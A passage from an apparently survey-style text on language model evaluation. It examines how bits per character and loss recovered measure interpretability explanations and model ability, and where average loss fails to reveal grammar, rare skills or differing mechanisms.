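| BPC with the part ablated | BPC with the explanation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 5.20 | 1.30 | 97.5% |
| 2.20 | 1.30 | 90% |
| 1.50 | 1.30 | 67% |
| 1.25 | 1.30 | −100% |

Using the explanation adds 0.10 bits of loss in every row. The score is negative in the last row because the explanation predicts worse than the ablated network.

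Setting a part to zero often does a lot of damage, because later layers receive values unlike any they received in training. Replacing the part with its average value usually does less damage, so the same explanation gets a lower percentage. A paper that reports only the percentage therefore omits information readers need, whereas the added loss can be compared directly with the loss added by other changes to the same model.

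Zero ablation is nevertheless common. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses it to define loss recovered, so that an all-zero explanation scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same definition.

### Sparse autoencoders

These papers study sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to explain token-based language models. A sparse autoencoder replaces the model's internal values at one point with a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large learned dictionary. A feature might be active only in legal text, for example. If people can understand each feature, the short list of active features explains the model's state at that point.

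In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Its loss recovered was 98.2% when measured against zero ablation, but substituting it into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. Gao and colleagues prefer the second measure because zero ablation raises the loss so much that even a very poor explanation can get a high percentage.

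More recent results also show that a small added loss can cancel a large improvement in the model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the added loss for nine models. The table gives the losses for five of them, converted from nats to bits per token. In the last column, the first principal component (the component along which the internal values vary most) keeps its original value instead of going through the autoencoder.

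| Model | Original loss | Added by the autoencoder | Added with the main component restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.603 | 0.156 | 0.140 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.280 | 0.343 | 0.307 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.931 | 0.129 | 0.125 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.621 | 0.167 | 0.094 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.161 | 0.116 | 0.113 |

The two Pythia models can be compared directly because they use the same tokenizer and made the same number of predictions. With the autoencoder inserted, the model with 6.9 billion parameters has a loss of 4.623 bits per token. This is slightly worse than the loss of the unmodified model with 1.4 billion parameters, so inserting the autoencoder removes the whole benefit of using a model five times as large.

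For Qwen, restoring one component reduces the added loss by 44%. Much of the added loss in that model therefore seems to come from a single direction, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that all of the features are poor.

A small added loss does not show that people can understand the features either. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, calls the balance between accuracy and the number of active features "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating them. Small improvements in this balance did not always make the features more useful for interpretation.

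### Training with a fixed set of codes

Researchers can also train a token model to work with simplified internal values, instead of adding an explanation afterwards. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) describes an early example for transformers. At each layer, the method compares the internal values with a fixed library of patterns, called codes. It keeps the few most similar codes and passes on only their sum. Each code is either on or off, so a researcher does not have to interpret intermediate strengths.

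They tested the method on artificial text with a known structure, generated by a machine with 100 states, each written as two digits. From each state the machine could move to ten others with equal probability, so a perfect predictor would need log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, per move. The part of the network they examined had only 128 neurons per layer, but it had codes that responded to particular states. Those codes identified the states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons.

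The most restricted version allowed one code at a time. It increased the loss by 0.13 bits per digit, but the share of valid moves in the text it generated fell from 96.8% to 63.7%. Using more codes at once made both the increase in loss and the drop in valid moves smaller, but it also made the list of codes to interpret longer.

Tamkin and colleagues tested a model with 410 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, where its loss was 2.41 nats per token. Restricting each attention head, a unit that mixes information from different positions, to eight codes raised the loss to 2.74, slightly worse than the 2.72 of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Allowing 64 codes instead brought the loss down to 2.55, recovering more than half of the lost performance.

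### Models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) simplified the connections instead. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron connected to only a few others.

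The OpenAI team trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the correct closing quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do it when they replaced everything else with its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

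The circuit for closing quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. This circuit is a more specific finding than the quotation cell that Karpathy and colleagues found in an LSTM, because it also shows which parts produce the prediction.

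Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a longer list would dilute the average. As they expected, the full model often left out a closing bracket on long nested lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting a failure outside the cases used to find an explanation is stronger evidence for it than a good score on familiar examples.

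The result also depends on the method of ablation. Gao and colleagues replaced unused parts with their averages, but acknowledge that a stricter test would use values from other text chosen at random. In early attempts, they found this test much harder to pass. Swapping values between two similar prompts was easier, but could miss part of a circuit. In one task, the model had to track whether a variable was a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so swapping values between them could not reveal the part that copied the name.

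The sparse models were easier to understand, but they needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as ordinary models with the same loss. When the total number of weights was fixed, setting more of them to zero produced smaller circuits but a higher loss. Larger models improved on both measures, though Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes this as an open problem.

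### Models with few active neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited how many neurons could be active instead of how many connections the neurons had. In each layer of their small transformer, only the eight most active of 8,192 feedforward neurons could affect the output. They trained the model on short children's stories and compared it with an ordinary model that had the same loss but only 1,024 feedforward neurons per layer.

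To measure readability, they gave GPT-4o-mini the passages in which a neuron was most active and asked it to describe the neuron, then use that description to decide whether the neuron would be active in each of 20 new examples. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same loss | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | 66.7% |
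| Eight active neurons | 8,192 | 86.6% |

Width alone explains little of the improvement, since the ordinary model with 8,192 neurons scored only 66.7%. In this comparison, the more readable model uses no more bits per character but needs eight times as many neurons.

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits. The loss approximately followed this formula, where M is the width relative to the hidden state and K is the number of active neurons:

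loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%. According to the formula, making the layers 2.3 times as wide would offset this increase. All the models had five layers and trained on simple stories, so the extra width needed may be different for larger models or more varied text.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can also use loss recovered to test an explanation of a single weight. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero and recorded the passages where the transformer's predictions changed most. They showed these passages to a language model, which wrote short programs describing when the weight mattered. For example, a program might return "yes" after words like "shouted" and "called".

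They then restored the weight only where the program returned "yes" and calculated the share of the loss recovered, which had to be at least 75%. A program that always returned "yes" would recover 100% without explaining anything, so they added two limits. The program could return "yes" in no more than half of all positions, and restoring the weight only where it returned "no" had to recover at most 25% of the loss.

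| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages leave out zero weights. For Pythia, almost all the apparently successful explanations failed on new text. An explanation therefore needs to be tested on unseen text, for the same reason a language model does.

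Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights failed the test. A successful program describes when a weight matters, but not how it affects the prediction.

### Counting the bits in an explanation

Loss recovered does not penalize complexity. An exact copy of the missing part would recover 100% of the loss, but it would be as hard to understand as the original. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) therefore also measures an explanation's description length, which is the number of bits needed to write it down.

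For a sparse autoencoder, the description has two parts. One is the list of active features for each token, and the other is the dictionary that turns features back into the model's internal values. If a dictionary has D features, it takes log₂ D bits to identify one of them. With L active features and B bits for the strength of each, the list takes at most about:

L × (B + log₂ D) bits per token

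Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three ways to describe the internal state of GPT-2, with B set to 7.

| Description | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 65 active features out of 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.61) | 1,405 |
| All 768 original values | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One feature for every possible text of 128 tokens | 7 + 1,999 | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last description because it multiplies 7 by 1,999, but the formula adds them. Correcting this does not change the main result, because the ordinary autoencoder still has the shortest list. However, its description is less accurate than the other two, capturing only 93% of the variation in the original values.

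The dictionary adds a fixed number of bits to the total, as the size of the model does in a compression contest. A dictionary of 25,000 features, each made of 768 8-bit numbers, takes about 154 million bits. Spread over a billion tokens, this adds only about 0.15 bits per token. A dictionary with a feature for every possible text of 128 tokens would be too large to write down.

The explanation with the shortest description can also differ from the one with the fewest active features. Suppose two properties, A and B, each occur 10% of the time. An autoencoder can have one feature for each, or three features for "only A", "only B" and "both". The table compares these options when A and B occur independently and when they usually occur together.

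| How often both occur | Features | Average number active | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% (independent) | only A, only B, both | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 9% (usually together) | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 9% (usually together) | only A, only B, both | 0.11 | 0.598 |

The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average. But when A and B are independent, it takes more bits and gives people an extra feature to learn that adds no information. When A and B usually occur together, the extra feature shortens the description.

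Ayonrinde and colleagues set a limit on error and choose the shortest description that meets it. When they tried this on images of handwritten digits, the best features looked like pen strokes that could be part of several digits. Autoencoders with fewer active features learned shapes close to whole digits, and those with more active features learned small fragments.

The same approach can combine accuracy and simplicity in a single number for a character-level model. Suppose one explanation adds 0.10 BPC, and a more detailed one adds only 0.05 but takes 200,000 more bits to write down. On a text of one million characters, the detailed explanation saves 50,000 bits of surprisal, which is less than its extra length. On ten million characters it saves 500,000 bits and has the lower total, so which explanation is better depends on how much text it has to cover.

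A short description can still be unreadable, as a compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people can understand each feature without knowing which others are active. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures how concise an explanation is by counting the bits in its feature list. Neither count includes the words needed to explain what the features mean. A list of 65 features takes 1,405 bits, but it is useful only to someone who already knows what those features stand for.

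## What an average in bits does not show

People who report a low BPC usually hope it means the model also knows more facts, writes better code or handles grammar better. Among the networks trained on Amazon reviews, those with a much lower BPC were better at recognizing sentiment, but small differences in BPC were a poor guide. Most of the evidence comes from studies of token models, and those studies have found much the same.

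### Bits and benchmark scores

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* compares 31 public models on 12 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with known answers. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, Python programming and mathematics. For each area, the researchers collected 98 to 131 million characters of matching text (web pages, Python code and mathematics papers). They plotted each model's BPC on this text against its average benchmark score.

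The correlation was −0.93 overall and about −0.94 to −0.95 within each area. A correlation of −1 would mean that all the models lie exactly on a falling straight line. The typical error of the overall line was 3.1 percentage points.

The researchers gave every model the same 1,900 tokens of context, ran all the benchmarks with the same settings, and used the newest text they could, from 2023, so that few models would have trained on it. They did not control how the models were built. Larger models with more training data tend to have lower BPC and higher benchmark scores, so the correlation can help predict a score, but it does not show that better compression causes higher scores.

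The line is also much less useful for comparing two similar models. The table shows pairs with almost the same BPC.

| Text | Model | BPC | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | Deepseek-coder-6.7b | 0.262 | 46.6 |
| Python code | Codellama-7b | 0.268 | 32.7 |
| Python code | Deepseek-coder-1.3b | 0.316 | 32.0 |
| Python code | Falcon-40b | 0.320 | 20.7 |
| Mathematics papers | Qwen-72b | 0.415 | 58.1 |
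| Mathematics papers | Llemma-34b | 0.416 | 42.3 |

A straight line fitted to all 28 published coding results rises by about 2.4 points for every 0.01 that BPC falls. It predicts a gap of about 1.4 points between the first two models, but the real gap is 13.9.

The researchers suspect that the Deepseek-coder models were trained on private data similar to the coding benchmarks, though they could not check this. They had better evidence about the Qwen models, which gave unusually high probabilities to even the least likely tokens in two mathematics benchmarks. This suggests that the questions were in their training data, so the researchers left Qwen out when they calculated the correlation for mathematics. That is reasonable, but the correlation then describes models that were not trained on the test questions or similar data, and BPC alone is not enough to identify those models.

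Some of the scatter may come from tokenization. These BPC scores count one tokenization of each text, a shortcut that added between 0.12 and 0.17 bits per byte in the earlier test of four models. Scores on the web pages range only from 0.527 to 0.649.

The correlation also depends on the text used to measure BPC. It became much weaker when the researchers compared mathematics benchmarks with BPC on web pages, or knowledge benchmarks with BPC on code. When models had to solve mathematics problems by writing programs, BPC on a mixture of Python code and mathematics papers gave a better fit than BPC on either alone.

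Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the coding comparison with newer models and found no clear correlation. They attributed this partly to the benchmark scores, because many models answered in the wrong format and some had trained on instructions similar to the tests. They therefore briefly trained every model on the same 4,995 examples to teach it the format. They also added tests in other programming languages and tasks such as repairing and explaining code, and measured BPC on 17 million characters of recent code.

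After these changes, BPC had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score. On a logarithmic curve, each equal fall in BPC multiplies the score by the same factor instead of adding the same number of points. This cannot continue forever, since no score can exceed 100%. Xuyang and colleagues chose the logarithm after comparing how well both curves fitted these models, so the choice still needs testing on other models. The fit was worse for individual tasks and for the database language SQL. They acknowledge that the relationship is not yet accurate enough to calculate a model's coding ability from its BPC.

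### Predicting results during training

Developers often train several small models on different data and use the results to decide how to train a large one. Benchmark accuracy is a poor guide here because small models may fail nearly every question. A score in bits is more sensitive. If the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 0.001 to 0.01, its loss on that answer falls by 3.3 bits, although the model may still get the question wrong.

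Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured this advantage on 30 benchmarks. They calculated the surprisal of each right answer and divided it by its length in bytes, instead of counting right answers. They then checked how often 150-million-parameter models trained on 25 different collections of text ranked in the same order as 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same collections.

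| Benchmark | Agreement using the usual score | Agreement using BPB |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (Python) | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HellaSwag (completing passages) | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3% | 72.7% |

Agreement improved on 90% of the benchmarks. In a separate test, the researchers used small models to predict the results of a model with 13 billion parameters, and using BPB reduced the prediction error on 73.3% of the benchmarks. But on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, the error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

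Heineman and colleagues define the agreement as a comparison of small and large models on the same measure. A high figure for BPB therefore means that the ranking in BPB stays stable as models grow, which is not quite the same as predicting which large model will answer the most questions correctly. Suppose the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 0.2 to 0.3, while the probability it gives to a wrong answer rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The right answer takes fewer bits than before, but the wrong answer is now more probable.

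Two papers from 2026 also compare measures during training. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* reports that BPB on benchmark answers generally changes more smoothly than accuracy. Where the BPB curve had a clear minimum, the best training settings by BPB were nearly the same as the best by loss on ordinary text. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* uses other statistics, calculated from a model's predictions on worked solutions by experts. For one 7-billion-parameter model, forecasts of later benchmark results based on these statistics had about half the error of forecasts based on loss. The researchers chose among 80 such statistics after seeing how they performed, so the advantage may be smaller on a new model. Still, the result suggests that the average loss leaves out information contained in the individual predictions.

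### Lower perplexity and worse grammar

The relationship can also reverse. In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) trained four kinds of neural network and an n-gram model on newspaper datasets of four sizes. They compared each model's perplexity with its results on 34 sets of grammar tests. In a simple test, a model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet".

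On the largest training text, an ordinary LSTM had a perplexity of 57.09 per word. A recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), which learns to predict sentence diagrams along with words, had a perplexity of 69.57. The RNNG therefore needed about 0.29 more bits per word, or roughly 0.05 per character. It still did clearly better than the LSTM on grammar across the experiments.

All the models in this comparison used the same training and test sentences, so differences in the text cannot explain the result. The RNNG also received sentence diagrams from another program, though, and the LSTM did not. The RNNG's perplexity may also be slightly too high, because a sentence's exact probability is a sum over all its possible diagrams and Hu and colleagues included only the most probable ones.

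Vocabulary was another problem. The transformer in the study had the lowest perplexity on the two larger training texts and did well on grammar, but its vocabulary of word fragments came from a model trained on far more text. When it used whole words in a preliminary test, its perplexity was still good but its grammar results dropped sharply.

*Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (2021) removes this problem by giving all its models the same word fragments. Models trained on the same text had very similar perplexities, yet their grammar results differed widely, and models that also learned sentence diagrams did better. *Composition, Attention, or Both?* (2022) reports that learning from sentence diagrams generally improved both perplexity and grammar results. But among the models that used diagrams, some had lower perplexity and worse grammar results than others. Both papers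 calculate perplexity for the models that use diagrams with the correct diagram given, so those perplexities are approximations.

### Equal loss and different abilities

Liu, Xie and colleagues designed a stricter comparison in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022). They generated artificial text from processes with known probabilities, including a random grammar and a hidden Markov model. This let them calculate the lowest possible loss and train networks until the loss was almost that low. The networks filled in missing words instead of predicting the next one, but their loss was still an average surprisal.

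The researchers then tested how well a simple classifier could use each network's internal values for another task, such as identifying a hidden symbol of the grammar. They found three ways to change the classifier's accuracy while the loss stayed almost the same. Accuracy kept rising when they trained a network for longer after its loss had levelled off. It was also higher for larger networks than for smaller ones, and lower when they added a training goal meant to harm performance on the later task.

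The networks compared on training time and training goal had the same design and learned from the same kind of text, so only the training can explain the difference. Liu and colleagues found that the better networks tended to have flatter solutions, meaning small changes to their weights increased the loss less. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that ordinary training favours flat solutions.

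The experiments have two limits. First, networks trained on natural language are probably still far from the lowest possible loss, so differences in prediction may matter more for them. Second, the classifier measures how easily information can be extracted from a network, while the grammar tests measure what a model predicts without further training.

### A skill needed once in 10,000 characters

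An average can also hide a complete failure if the failure is rare. Suppose a model needs a skill at one character in 10,000, such as closing a bracket that opened much earlier. With the skill, it gives the right character a probability of 0.96, and without it only 0.03. Losing the skill adds log₂ (0.96 ÷ 0.03) = 5 bits at each of these characters, but BPC rises by only

5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0005

A test set of 300,000 characters, the size Karpathy and colleagues used, would contain about 30 such places. Failing at all of them would add 150 bits to a model's total loss. Karpathy and colleagues' scores have a standard deviation of up to 0.0058 bits per character, if their losses are in nats. Over the whole test set, that is up to 1,730 bits, more than eleven times the 150 bits added by the missing skill.

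A longer test reduces random variation in BPC less than it would if characters were independent. Characters in the same document tend to be easy or hard to predict together, so a few difficult documents can change the average. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* reports BPC for the same model on three random samples of 131 million characters each, and the results varied by about 0.002. If the characters were independent, about 40 million would bring the standard deviation of the average down to 0.0005 bits.

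Testing two models on the same text removes most of this variation, because a difficult document raises both scores. If the models differed only at those 30 characters, the 150 bits would be easy to detect. But separately trained models differ at almost every character. A model that lacks the skill but saves 0.001 bits per character through better spelling would still score better.

BPC on general text therefore cannot show whether a model has a piece of knowledge it rarely needs. Loss recovered has the same weakness, since an explanation could leave out the bracket skill and still recover almost all of the loss.

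The score is better evidence of whether a model has learned patterns that occur constantly in text. About one in six characters in ordinary English is a space. An extra 5 bits on every space would add 0.83 BPC, so a model that scores 1.2 has almost certainly learned where most spaces go.

### Equal scores from different mechanisms

Two models can have the same BPC even if one is better at spelling and the other at punctuation. Even models that make the same predictions can compute them differently.

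Liu and colleagues considered an extreme case, a "look-up table" whose internal values are the correct probabilities for the missing word, which gives it the lowest possible loss. Yet a classifier did worse on later tasks with these values than with those of a trained network, so the trained network's values contained useful information in a more accessible form.

Character-level networks offer a less artificial example. The best LSTM and the best GRU that Karpathy and colleagues trained on *War and Peace* differed by only about 0.007 bits per character, and their LSTMs and GRUs tended to give the same next character the highest probability. But the researchers examined the gates and found that the first layer of a three-layer GRU seemed to make little use of its previous state, while they found no memory cells in the LSTM that consistently discarded their old values. The networks therefore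 seem to distribute their memory of the text differently. This is only partial evidence of different algorithms, because the gates have different roles in the two designs and the researchers did not trace the whole computation.

Such a difference could matter for the bracket counters described earlier. The ISAN's shifting 1 and the sparse transformer's average can both work and give the same BPC on short lists, but the average becomes unreliable on long ones.

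### Choosing the text to fit the skill

A defender of BPC can reply that researchers could average over only the characters that require the skill. In the bracket example, the models differ by 5 bits per character over those 30 characters, compared with 0.0005 over the whole text. If surprisal varies as much at these characters as elsewhere, the standard error is at most about 0.6 bits, so the difference would be clear from the same 300,000 characters.

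Measuring the relevant characters separately largely answers the objection about rare skills, and researchers already do this. Karpathy and colleagues examined closing braces separately, and Heineman and colleagues measured bits only on the correct answers to benchmark questions. But a model can predict a character well for the wrong reason. For example, it might predict a closing brace from the indentation alone.

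Paired sentences help rule out such shortcuts. Hu and colleagues used sentences such as "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home," in sets of four. Readers first take "kicked" as the main verb, so "found" surprises them. Replacing "kicked" with "forgotten", or adding "who was", removes the ambiguity. The surprisals in the table are invented.

| Text before "found" | Surprisal of "found" in bits |
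|---|---|
| The child kicked in the chaos | 12 |
| The child forgotten in the chaos | 9 |
| The child who was kicked in the chaos | 8 |
| The child who was forgotten in the chaos | 7.5 |

A model passes if it assigns "found" a higher probability in the second and third sentences than in the first, and if changing the verb makes less difference when "who was" is present. Here, changing the verb makes "found" 3 bits less surprising without "who was" and 0.5 bits less surprising with it, so the model passes. A model that only associates "forgotten" with "found" would fail, because the reduction would be about the same in both cases.

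These tests control for more than a score on ordinary text can, but each set usually has only 20 to 30 examples. With 25 examples and a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 10 percentage points. The tests also cover only 16 of the 47 phenomena in the introductory syntax textbook that Hu and colleagues used as a checklist. A model can also pass while giving both words very low probabilities. For example, it passes the simple test about keys if it gives "are" a probability of 0.002 and "is" 0.001. Reporting the surprisals along with the pass rate would show this.

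Choosing the text also means deciding in advance what to test, which BPC does not require. A researcher who never thinks of long nested lists will not discover that a model fails on them. Published tests can also end up in training data, as the Qwen results suggest, whereas ordinary text is easy to replace with newer text.

Targeted tests answer the objection about mechanisms less well. They can distinguish two mechanisms only where their predictions differ, for example on a long list of brackets. If a look-up table and a trained network give the same probabilities in every context, a researcher can't tell them apart with any test text and has to examine their internal values.
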